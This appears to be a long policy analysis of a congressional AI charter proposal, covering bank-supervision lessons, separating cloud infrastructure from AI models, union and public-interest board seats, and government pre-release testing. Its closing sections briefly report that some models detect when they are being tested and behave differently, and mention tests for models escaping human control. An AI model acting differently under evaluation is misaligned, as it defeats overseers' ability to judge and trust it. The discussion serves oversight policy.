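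Rapid growth was part of the reason. SVB had earned good ratings as a smaller bank, and a new team of supervisors was reluctant to lower them so soon. The rules also gave the bank a long time to meet the standards for large banks. AI companies can grow even faster (Anthropic's valuation roughly tripled between March and September 2025), so a long grace period for a startup that outgrew its charter could repeat the mistake.

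The Federal Reserve also blamed a 2018 law and its own policies for weakening the requirements on banks of SVB's size and making supervisors less assertive. A witness who testified to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued instead that supervisors were assertive enough but concentrated on procedures and minor risks. The 31 findings fit that account fairly well. An AI regulator could do the same, since it is easier to check that a company has a safety committee than to find out whether its model is safe.

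Some of the numbers also misled supervisors. SVB got the highest rating for capital in August 2022, and it looked safe on a standard measure of stable funding because that measure included large uninsured deposits. When the bank's own model showed too much interest rate risk, its managers changed the assumptions. Supervisors could easily misjudge an AI developer as well, because they would not have the century of financial statistics that guides bank supervision.

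The insurance and the receivership worked much better than the supervision. The government protected all of SVB's depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit, and they could get their money the following Monday. The FDIC estimated that this would cost its insurance fund $20 billion. Jayapal would copy the supervision, but AI has nothing like the insurance or the receiver to limit the damage when supervision fails.

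The mandatory penalties that Swenson describes would deal with one cause of the delay. The GAO found that the Federal Reserve's procedures gave examiners ten factors to consider but often no measurable point for taking stronger action. It recommended clearer criteria and asked Congress to consider requiring regulators to act on warning signs other than low capital, such as poor management. Federal Reserve officials defended examiners' discretion, saying that fixed criteria could leave them little room to deal with new kinds of risk.

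That objection is stronger for AI, where the risks change every few months. But some triggers would stay useful however the technology changed. If a company had not fixed a serious security flaw within 60 days, for example, the law could bar it from releasing new models until it did. The Authority could easily check whether the company had met the deadline.

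## Separating AI models from computing infrastructure and platforms

Jayapal also borrows the banking principle of structural separation, which bars one company from owning certain pairs of businesses. According to Broadband Breakfast, a company would have to choose between owning AI infrastructure and owning AI systems, and a chartered AI company would also have to stay out of search, social media and sectors such as retail and banking. Bans on cross-shareholdings, shared executives and exclusive bundles would stop companies from rebuilding these ties in other ways.

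Jayapal's answer about Amazon Web Services on 1 December, which Saxena reported, settles only one part of one company's case.

### Eight companies under the rules

Most of the leading companies would have to give something up, but the framework is too short to settle exactly what.

| Company | AI infrastructure | AI systems | Search, social media and other barred businesses | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
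| Amazon | Amazon Web Services, Trainium chips | Nova, Alexa+ | Online store, Whole Foods, Amazon Pharmacy | Gives up its models or its cloud. **Unclear** whether it could keep both the cloud and the store |
| Google | Google Cloud, TPU chips | Gemini | Google Search, YouTube, Isomorphic Labs | Gives up Gemini, or else nearly everything other than Gemini. **Unclear** whether it could keep both the cloud and search |
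| Microsoft | Azure, Maia chips | Copilot, MAI models | Bing, LinkedIn | Gives up its models. **Unclear** whether Word could still include Copilot |
| Meta | Data centers, its own chips | Muse | Facebook, Instagram | Gives up its models or its social networks. **Unclear** whether the networks could still use AI to choose posts |
| SpaceX | Data centers in Memphis | Grok | X | Separates Grok from X. **Unclear** whether Grok could keep the data centers |
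| Nvidia | AI chips, cloud services | Nemotron | None | Gives up its models. **Unclear** whether models it gives away count |
| OpenAI | Data center projects with partners, its own chip design | GPT models, ChatGPT | Web search in ChatGPT | **Unclear** whether it could keep its data centers, chip design or web search |
| Anthropic | Planned data centers | Claude | Web search in Claude | **Unclear** whether it could own data centers or offer web search |

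Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic build or plan data centers mainly to run their own models. Read literally, the rule would make them rent computing power from other companies, so they would depend more on cloud providers. A bill could exempt data centers that a developer uses only for itself. But Google could then keep Gemini by refusing to rent computers to other developers, which would leave them with one fewer supplier.

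Amazon's obligations depend on whether a company that owns only infrastructure needs a charter. If it doesn't, Amazon could sell off its models and keep both its cloud and its store. The Charter Authority would then have no charter to withdraw if Amazon mistreated the developers that rent its computers. If infrastructure companies do need charters, the ban on retail would apply to Amazon, and it would also have to split its cloud from its store.

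Copilot shows how hard it is to take AI out of other software. It is an AI product, so Microsoft presumably could not own both it and Azure. Microsoft might let a separate company supply an assistant for Word, as it already lets outside developers supply add-ins. Separating AI from search would be harder because Google has used language models to interpret queries since 2019, and a search engine would be noticeably worse without them. Google could license a model from an independent developer, but Swenson writes that AI should not be "baked into" the main internet platforms at all.

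The ban on search could also protect Google. ChatGPT searches the web and answers questions that people used to type into a search engine. If that counts as taking part in search, OpenAI would have to switch off a feature that has given Google some of its first serious competition in two decades.

### Shares, directors and ways around the rules

After OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, and Nvidia has invested in both developers. All four investors would have to sell. Selling shares is much simpler than dividing a business, though selling so many at once would push the price down.

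Section 8 of the Clayton Act already prevents one person from being a director or officer of two competing firms, according to American Action Forum, a center-right think tank. Jayapal's ban on shared directors would matter more between a supplier and its customer, such as a cloud company and a model developer, because they might not compete with each other.

Companies could still form close ties without buying shares or signing an exclusive deal. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a model developer, and paid about $650 million, mostly to license its technology. Nvidia later made a $20 billion deal with the chip startup Groq in which it took a non-exclusive license and hired Groq's chief executive and other key employees. A bill would have to treat deals like these as purchases, or companies could easily avoid the ban on cross-shareholdings.

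Splitting a company doesn't immediately give its parts different owners. When the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, its shareholders received shares in each of the 34 resulting companies, and John D. Rockefeller remained a leading owner of all of them. If Amazon gave its shareholders stock in a new AI company, Jeff Bezos would be a major owner of both, so he might still want Amazon's cloud business to treat the new company well. The two groups of owners would overlap less as people traded shares, but this could take years.

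### How a cloud company could hurt a rival

Suppose a cloud company earns $30 million a year from renting chips to a developer whose model competes with its own. If the cloud company refuses to renew the contract and the developer can't rent chips elsewhere, customers worth $50 million a year in profit switch to the cloud company's model, leaving it $20 million a year better off. If the developer can rent from someone else, the cloud company loses the $30 million a year and gains nothing.

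It could also take less obvious steps, such as giving its own researchers the newest chips several months early or discounting storage for customers who choose its model. It may be able to tell from a developer's orders when a big training run is coming.

In January 2025, shortly before Khan left the FTC, the agency's staff published a report on three such relationships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The report was based on documents and answers that the FTC had ordered the five companies to provide. The cloud companies had together invested more than $20 billion, and the developers had to spend a large part of that money on their investors' cloud services. In return, the cloud companies got various rights to share in revenue, be consulted on decisions, and see sensitive technical and business information.

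The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for a developer to switch clouds and for other startups to get chips and engineers. The staff's work is good evidence about the contracts but doesn't show how much harm they cause, because the staff did not measure prices or compare developers with and without such partners.

Later deals suggest the cloud companies still want their rivals' business. In October 2025 Google agreed to let Anthropic use up to a million of its chips, and the next month OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Small startups can't bargain with several suppliers the way developers of that size can, and a chip shortage would hurt them first.

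Companies that sell both models and products built on them face the same temptation, and Jayapal's split would not separate those businesses. In June 2025 Anthropic, which sells its own coding tool, cut off most of the coding startup Windsurf's direct access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Jayapal's proposal could address such a case only through its separation orders, and only if the developer dominated its market.

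### What joint ownership can pay for

If a chip costs $10,000 to make and its seller charges $40,000, a developer that designs its own chips avoids most of the markup, though it has to pay for the design. Google has designed its own chips since about 2015. Its chip designers also work with the people who train its models, so they can learn what the next model will need before they finish the next chip. Two separate companies could share such plans under a contract, but each would worry about the other passing them to a competitor.

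Joint ownership has also let Google use its large advertising profits to fund research that had no early customers. Its DeepMind laboratory lost £477 million in 2019, the year before DeepMind's AlphaFold system largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017.

Independent laboratories now raise tens of billions of dollars from investors, so Jayapal can argue that AI research no longer needs a wealthy parent company. But some of that money came from the cloud companies whose investments she would ban. OpenAI turned to Microsoft in 2019, when few other investors would have put $1 billion into a laboratory with hardly any revenue. If the ban had been in force then, Google might have faced weaker competition.

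Nvidia's free models present a similar problem. The company sells more chips when more people use AI, so it has a reason to spend money on models and give them away. If it had to stop, universities and startups would lose a useful American alternative to the Chinese open models.

### Khan's article and Jayapal's earlier bill

Khan made the modern case for these rules in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, a 2019 article in the Columbia Law Review. She argued that a dominant platform has a conflict of interest when it competes with the businesses that depend on it. It can place its own products more prominently and use what it learns about the other businesses to copy them.

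American law has often dealt with such conflicts by separating the businesses. In 1906, Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because a railroad that owned coal mines could put competing mines at a disadvantage. Three years later, the Supreme Court decided that a railroad could still carry coal from a company whose shares it owned, which left much of the problem in place. Jayapal's proposed ban on cross-shareholdings would close a similar loophole in AI.

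Khan also argued that separation is easier to enforce than a rule requiring fair treatment. A regulator can look up who owns a company, but to prove unfair treatment it has to understand how an algorithm ranks products, and the company can change the algorithm the following week. This is probably her best argument for applying the same approach to cloud computing, where an outsider would struggle to tell whether a service was slowed deliberately or by a technical fault.

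Jayapal's Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021 would have put much of this into law. The bill covered platforms with at least 50 million monthly users or 100,000 business users in the United States, if the owner's market value or annual sales exceeded $600 billion. It would have barred the owner from keeping another business that sold products or services on the platform or otherwise created a conflict of interest. The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill 21 to 20.

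The charter framework applies much more broadly than the 2021 bill, which affected only a few very large companies, and only those of their businesses that conflicted with their platforms. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, the new rule has neither limit. A 20-person startup that trained a small model and rented out its spare chips at night would violate the rule, even though it would pose little threat to anyone.

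### Glass-Steagall

Jayapal wants Amazon to make a kind of choice that large companies have made before, fairly quickly. The Banking Act of 1933, better known as Glass-Steagall, separated commercial from investment banking. It gave banks a year to choose between taking deposits and underwriting corporate securities, which means buying a company's new shares or bonds and selling them to investors. J.P. Morgan kept its deposit business, and in 1935 several of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley.

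It is less clear that Congress had a good reason to demand this. Reformers had worried that a bank would sell a struggling company's bonds to unsuspecting customers so that the company could repay a bad loan from the bank. *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (1994), by the economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan, tested this concern using securities issued between 1921 and 1929. It matched securities underwritten by commercial banks' affiliates with similar ones underwritten by independent investment banks, based on features such as credit rating and date, and compared how many in each group defaulted.

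The banks' securities did better than others, whereas they should have done worse if the banks had been dumping bad debts on the public. Kroszner and Rajan concluded that investors knew about the conflict of interest and were wary of risky securities from banks, so the banks mostly sold good ones.

A 1997 study found that investors paid less for securities from a department inside a bank than for comparable ones from a separately incorporated affiliate. Many banks moved their securities business into affiliates before any law required it. Congress could start by requiring cloud companies to put their AI work in a subsidiary with its own accounts and directors, and order them to sell the subsidiary only if that failed.

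But the study weakens the case for Glass-Steagall much more than the case for Jayapal's split. Bond buyers could protect themselves by paying less or going elsewhere, while a startup that needs 10,000 chips this month may have to accept what the cloud company offers, even if it suspects that the company favors its own model.

Congress repealed the ban on common ownership of commercial and investment banks in 1999. JPMorgan Chase now owns both a national bank and one of the world's largest investment banks, though the national bank itself still can't underwrite most corporate securities. Jayapal writes in The Capitol Forum that structural separation is "built into national bank charters", which is true of the separation between banking and ordinary commerce. But her proposed separation of infrastructure from AI systems more closely resembles the ban that Congress repealed.

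### The Bell System

The breakup of the telephone monopoly is a better comparison, because it separated a network from businesses that needed to use it. AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, ran most local and long-distance telephone service, an equipment maker and a research laboratory, Bell Labs. Rivals in long distance and equipment had to connect to Bell's local lines and complained that Bell made this difficult.

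The government first tried a milder remedy in 1956, when Bell agreed to license its existing patents, nearly 8,000 of them, without charge. Martin Watzinger and colleagues, in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), found that other companies then built more new inventions on Bell's patents outside telecommunications, but found no measurable effect within telecommunications, where Bell could still keep competitors out.

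The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974 and settled in 1982. On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional firms. It kept its long-distance service, its equipment maker and Bell Labs. Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer's *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022) compared patents in telecommunications with patents in other technologies, before and after the split. It estimated that the breakup increased American telecommunications patents by 19%, and found that the increase came from companies unconnected with Bell.

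This is the best evidence for Jayapal's proposal. Free access to a monopolist's inventions did little for its direct competitors while the monopolist controlled the network, and separating the network seems to have helped. But computers and fiber optics were changing telecommunications at the same time, and comparing it with other technologies can only partly correct for that. Patent counts are also a poor measure of basic research. Bell Labs invented the transistor when telephone customers funded the lab through their bills, and it shrank in later decades as its owners faced more competition.

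Cloud computing is also less concentrated than local telephone service was. A telephone company that wanted to reach a home in Ohio usually had to use Bell's wire. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had a little over 60% of the cloud market, and a developer could also rent from Oracle or CoreWeave. A split would probably do more good in chips, where Nvidia has most of the market, but Nvidia's models are a small part of its business and pose little threat to its customers.

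### The Google advertising ruling

Jayapal wants Congress to order the split partly because courts rarely do. In the latest case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found in 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized parts of the market for software that sells advertising space on websites. According to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), Google had unlawfully tied its ad exchange, which runs the auctions, to the program that publishers use to manage their ad space, and had written auction rules that favored its own business. The Justice Department and 17 states asked the judge to make Google sell both products.

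On 2 September 2026, the judge refused to order a forced sale. Her full opinion, unsealed two weeks later, called such a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Google will instead have to make its tools work with competing products, give publishers more data about the auctions and appoint an internal monitor. She also thought AI might transform the industry before a long breakup was finished.

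Government lawyers had warned the judge that if Google kept its digital ads business intact, it could manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect", according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). The same worry led Khan to prefer separation. Google replied that its exchange handles 55 million requests per second and has to keep working.

Federal enforcers have tried three times to break up major technology companies and failed each time, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. One ruling let Google keep its advertising technology business. A different judge had refused in 2025 to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In the third case, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not shown that Meta held a monopoly in social media. Jayapal and her fellow caucus chairs called that decision "a judicial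 rubber stamp for unchecked monopoly power" in *Monopoly Busters Caucus Chairs Call Meta Monopoly Decision ‘Dead Wrong and Dangerous’*, published by her office. The government may still appeal the advertising ruling, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

Under the charter, the government would only have to show that Amazon or Google owned both kinds of business, not that it had a monopoly or had abused one. This would avoid years of litigation over what the companies had done, though they would certainly challenge the law itself in court.

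Spinning off Amazon's models would still face Brinkema's practical objection. Amazon has built its models to run on its own chips, so the new company would need a contract to keep using those chips. If the split took three years, the models Amazon owned at the start would be obsolete by the end. Most of the new company's value would be in its staff, who could leave.

### A narrower split

Congress could also regulate how cloud companies behave. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), a Vanderbilt University blueprint for federal legislation, includes rules on neutrality, data portability and interoperability as well as structural separation. A neutrality rule might require a cloud company to offer every developer the same prices and waiting times as its own AI team. Portability would make it easier for a developer to move its data to another provider. Both rules would help a startup whose cloud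 provider treats it badly, without requiring Amazon to divest anything.

An inspector could check prices and waiting times fairly easily, but would find it harder to police early access to a new chip or extra help from the engineers who designed it. Khan may therefore be right to prefer separation for the biggest suppliers. If Congress applied the ownership rule only to companies with more than, say, a tenth of the cloud market, it would cover Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic could still build its own data centers, and the startup could rent out its spare chips at night.

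## Union and public-interest seats on company boards

Jayapal's proposal would require every chartered company to have a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist on its board. The ownership rules alone would change what Amazon owns, but its shareholders would still choose all of its directors. In The Capitol Forum, Jayapal writes that AI companies should serve the public interest "instead of their shareholders".

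Broadband Breakfast describes the three seats in one sentence and doesn't say who would fill them. Employees might elect the union representative from among themselves, or a national union might send an official. Many companies would have no union to consult, since union contracts cover only about 6% of American private-sector workers (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*). Choosing the public-interest advocate is harder. A company could pick someone who favors its management, or a president could reward a donor with the seat. If the Charter Authority chose the advocate, it would then be inspecting a company whose decisions its own appointee had voted on.

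A bill would also have to specify whether the three directors get full votes and whose interests they must serve. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. An advocate who voted against a profitable product purely to protect the public could breach that duty. Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act would have rewritten the duty for the whole board, and Jayapal would need a similar clause for at least those three.

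### What one director can do

A board hires and fires the chief executive and approves budgets, large deals and new shares. It can also require its approval for other decisions, such as releasing a powerful model. It normally decides by majority vote. Large American companies have about eleven directors, so if everyone votes, the three directors in Jayapal's proposal would need three more votes for a majority.

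Even a director who loses every vote can learn things that outsiders can't. In Delaware, a director may inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. Suppose managers want to release an AI agent before testers have finished checking whether it can break into other companies' computers. The safety specialist could ask for the results so far, question the testers and propose a delay. If the rest of the board refused, the warning would still be in the minutes, where a prosecutor could read it after an accident.

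Directors have to know what information to ask for. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when the company released ChatGPT in November 2022, later said that the board had no advance notice and learned of the release on Twitter. Directors must also keep company secrets, so an advocate on the board who discovered a danger usually couldn't warn the public. A legal right to take such concerns to the Charter Authority might be more useful to these directors than their vote.

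The union representative would have to sit out the board's discussions about how to bargain with the union. Douglas Fraser, president of the United Auto Workers, did this after he joined Chrysler's board in 1980 as part of the deal that saved the company from bankruptcy. Jayapal's charter would require companies to bargain with their workers, so this conflict of interest would come up regularly.

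### Worker directors in Europe

Many European countries have codetermination, which gives workers a legal right to seats on company boards. In Germany, workers elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees. In bigger companies they elect half, but the shareholders' side can break a tie. The supervisory board appoints and monitors the executives, who sit on a separate board.

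Companies with worker directors are larger than those without and would probably pay better anyway, so it is hard to tell from comparing the two groups what worker directors achieve. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) avoids this problem by using a change in German law. Stock corporations formed before 10 August 1994 had to give workers a third of board seats, while those formed later had to do so only if they grew to 500 employees. The paper compares corporations formed shortly before and shortly after the cutoff. As a check, it makes the same comparison for limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

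Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages. The estimates rule out an increase of more than about 4%, while studies of American unions typically find that members earn 10% to 20% more. Companies with worker directors did not invest less, although Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted in 1979 that workers would use up a company's assets and scare off its investors. According to a summary of the German study, these companies had 40% to 50% more long-term capital than the others. Jäger and Schoefer, in their 2026 review, more cautiously describe "slightly higher capital intensity", so the safest conclusion is that worker directors did not reduce investment.

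In *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (2020), Christine Blandhol and colleagues found that workers in Norway earned more and had steadier pay at companies with worker directors. The advantage almost disappeared after they accounted for company size and union membership, because workers at other large, unionized companies also had higher and steadier pay.

In 1991, Finland gave workers at companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared companies just above that size with smaller ones, before and after the law. The law raised wages slightly and productivity by more. Finnish companies negotiate the details with their workers, and the two sides usually end up sharing information without workers gaining much power. This is fairly encouraging for Jayapal's proposal, since her three directors would also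 have more information than power.

Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer reviewed the wider evidence in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2021). They also studied ten major reforms across 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019, and found no significant effect on the growth of wages, productivity or income per person. But comparisons between countries are imprecise and could easily miss a moderate effect. A 2025 study by Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke of a French law that put workers on the boards of large companies found similar results. French employers and unions get along much worse than German ones, so the French study is some reason to think that worker directors would do little economic damage in the United States too.

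Jäger and Schoefer argue that the effects are small partly because worker directors are nearly always in the minority, so shareholders can outvote them. They also point out that many European workplaces already consult their staff informally, and that strong labor laws and industry-wide bargaining do some of what a worker director might otherwise do. American workers have less of either, so a board seat might matter more to them.

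### Whether worker directors make products safer

None of these studies measured whether a company's products were safe. The Finnish researchers examined workers' health, but a company can keep its programmers healthy and still release a dangerous model.

A worker director could help with safety because an engineer who knows that managers skipped a test may find it easier to tell a colleague on the board than to call a regulator. But workers also depend on the company's success, and they may care more about jobs than about strangers who use the product.

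Volkswagen shows that worker and government seats on a board do not always prevent misconduct. Workers' representatives hold half of the 20 seats on its supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony, a large shareholder, holds two more, which gives them a majority together. Volkswagen still sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, until American regulators exposed the cheating in 2015. The worker directors have been far more effective at protecting jobs. Two-thirds of the supervisory board must agree before the company can build or move a factory, so the worker directors can block a move on their own.

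This one scandal suggests that directors rarely discover what managers and engineers are hiding from them, even when those directors have many votes. It doesn't prove that worker directors are useless for safety, and a board without them might have done no better.

The technical safety specialist might be better placed to ask the right questions. When two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the company's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. Shareholders sued the directors over this, and in 2021 a Delaware judge let the case go ahead. Insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it. By then Boeing had set up a safety committee and recruited a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactor program.

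In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. A safety expert on the board can make sure that directors discuss safety and receive regular reports about it, but no director can personally check that workers have installed the bolts. Similarly, a director of an AI company could insist on seeing the results of every major safety test but would have to trust the people who ran the tests.

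### Directors whom the president appointed

The United States has little experience with union directors, but it has several times put people on company boards to represent the public. The Union Pacific Railroad had two such directors under its 1862 charter and five from 1864, alongside 15 whom the shareholders elected. The 1864 law gave the public's directors better access than most directors get by putting at least one of them on every committee and requiring them to visit the whole line. They also had to answer the interior secretary's questions about the company.

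The government directors still failed to stop the best-known corporate fraud of the period. The railroad's leading shareholders also owned a construction company, Crédit Mobilier, which charged the railroad far too much for building the line. The scandal became public only in 1872, when a New York newspaper, The Sun, reported it. One of the government directors, Congressman James Brooks, had obtained cheap Crédit Mobilier shares and put them in his son-in-law's name. The House censured him in 1873. Jayapal would therefore need to forbid her public-interest advocates and their families from owning shares in the company or its suppliers.

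Congress tried again with Comsat, a private company it created in 1962 to build a satellite communications network with other countries. The president appointed three of its 15 directors. The first three included George Meany, the head of the AFL-CIO, who served with the chairman of General Motors. The law gave the appointees the same votes as the other directors and did not tell them how to represent the public. The government probably had more influence through the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated Comsat's prices, than through the three appointees.

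Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, is the closest match for Jayapal's public-interest seat. From 1992 it had 18 directors, and the president appointed five of them. At least one of the five had to come from a group that represented consumers or communities, or to have made a career of housing people on low incomes. The law also reserved seats among the others for people from home building, mortgage lending and real estate.

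Fannie Mae's executives manipulated its accounts between 1998 and 2004, and its regulator later criticized the whole board for failing to keep itself informed. President George W. Bush stopped appointing directors in 2004, and the company had no presidential appointees on its board for the next four years. The government took control of it in September 2008, when mortgage losses threatened to bankrupt it.

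Presidents also used these seats to reward political allies. In 2000 Bill Clinton put Rahm Emanuel, his former adviser, on the board of Freddie Mac, a similar company with the same rule. A fixed term and a requirement for relevant experience would make this harder, but they would not help much if the president and the Senate wanted to appoint an ally.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI and Anthropic each already let a body outside the ordinary shareholders elect most of their directors. This is supposed to keep profit from overriding their missions. On paper, it goes much further than Jayapal's three seats.

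OpenAI's experience in November 2023 shows that even a majority of board seats may not be enough to control a company. The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Many employees admired Altman, and they also had a financial motive, because investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. A director elected by those employees would presumably have voted to bring him back.

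When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation held about 26% of the business but got the power to appoint and remove all of the business's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions with the company. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the business's mission, not its shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model.

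Jayapal could copy the rule on directors' duties at OpenAI, which would bind the whole board instead of relying on one advocate. The weakness at OpenAI is that nearly all of the foundation's directors also joined the board of the business, so they mostly supervise themselves. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist and the chair of the safety committee.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and are supposed to have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three. But according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the founders cast 50.1% of the shareholder votes through a special share, so they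 can fill those three seats by themselves. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but neither can vote on general matters.

Jayapal's complaint about shareholders fits Anthropic badly. Outside investors have little say there, and as a public benefit corporation, the company must weigh the interests of people it affects as well as its investors' returns. A better question is whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is independent of the founders.

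Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, without a vote by anyone outside the company, and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists four trustees: Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and the heads of a global health organization and a national security think tank. A fifth, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. That may have been a good appointment, but a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason not to annoy its managers.

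The trustees must also notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent, but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board. A separate committee on safety and risk consists of the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis and a former White House official.

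Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, doubts that Anthropic's trust would put safety first. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he calls it a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and says the founders and employees could together overrule it. Employees have their own class of shares, with votes on a few matters. Anthropic's workers may therefore have more formal power than a single union director would give them, though apparently only when they agree with the founders.

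Outsiders have also struggled to check how the trust works. In early October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust's governing agreement was still secret and asked Anthropic to publish it. Jayapal's charter could require companies to publish such agreements, which would cost them almost nothing.

Jayapal's three seats could unintentionally weaken Anthropic's trust. The trust elects four of the company's seven directors, so it would lose its majority if a law added three more. The new directors would then decide the outcome whenever the trust's directors disagreed with the founders' directors. On a board where shareholders had elected everyone else, as at Amazon, the same three directors would usually be outvoted.

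Congress could let the trust use two of its own seats for the safety specialist and the public-interest advocate. Only the union representative would need a new seat, but the trust would still drop to four votes out of eight. Anthropic would also be choosing its public watchdogs through a trust it set up, so the union representative might be the only one of the three picked by outsiders.

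## Government testing before release and shutdown by order

Jayapal would have federal officials test high-risk AI systems in isolated government facilities, because even a director with a right to see every safety test has to trust the company's own testers. No company could release such a system until the officials approved it. Federal safety inspectors could also order a company to shut a system down.

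Isolation presumably means using computers with no internet connection, so that a dangerous model can't reach other systems and thieves can't easily copy it. A bill would also have to define "high-risk", because different meanings of the term call for very different tests. The European Union's AI Act uses it for products such as software that screens job applicants, while Americans who worry about catastrophes usually mean frontier models.

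### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing program

In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. The department runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so its staff can check whether a model gives accurate advice on building a nuclear bomb. Most private testers are not allowed to see the classified information this requires.

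The program would cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and trained model on request. Testers would check whether a model could escape human control, help an enemy build weapons or pose other dangers. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The bill sets no minimum test result for release, so a developer that cooperated could still release a model that did terribly, though a written government warning would look very bad in a later lawsuit. The energy secretary would have about a year to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

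Jayapal would make approval binding from the start. Beginning with a trial period, as the senators propose, is a better way to learn which tests predict real harm, but Jayapal's approach is better if a catastrophic model might arrive during that period. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Energy Department block a release only for the few dangers it already knows how to test for, and adding others as the tests improve.

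### Drugs and nuclear reactors

Trump administration officials have also considered requiring developers to get a license before release, much as drug makers need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). A company that tests a heart drug counts heart attacks among patients who take it and among similar patients who don't. The FDA knows before the trial starts what a failure would look like. Nuclear regulators have even more exact limits. If a reactor loses its cooling water, the metal casing around the fuel must stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, and engineers can calculate whether it will.

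Government approval sometimes fails to keep unsafe products off the market. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it five years later because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

Frontier models have no equivalent of the 2,200-degree limit. One model can write software, advise patients and run a company's purchasing, and it could do harm in ways nobody has anticipated. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a blueprint for federal rules because the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist.

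Narrower products are easier to test. To check hiring software, an official can submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often the software favors one group. Government approval would therefore work best for narrow products, whose mistakes are usually the easiest to correct afterward.

The government would also need skilled testers, and AI companies can pay them far more than it can. The Great American AI Act draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Jayapal's Charter Authority would need the same freedom to set pay.

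### How much a clean test proves

Suppose testers ask a chatbot 3,000 randomly chosen questions and get no dangerous answers. They can then be about 95% confident that it answers dangerously less than once in 1,000 questions. At a billion questions a day, it could still give nearly a million dangerous answers daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would need to ask about 3 million questions without getting a dangerous answer.

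Criminals don't ask random questions, either. They try one wording after another until something works, and they have much longer than the testers did.

Testing is even harder when the danger is that the model might deceive people. Some models already detect when they are being tested and behave differently. An isolated government facility could make this worse, because a model with no internet connection might detect that its surroundings were artificial.

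METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Anthropic had said that the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misalignment (their pursuit of goals that people did not intend) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

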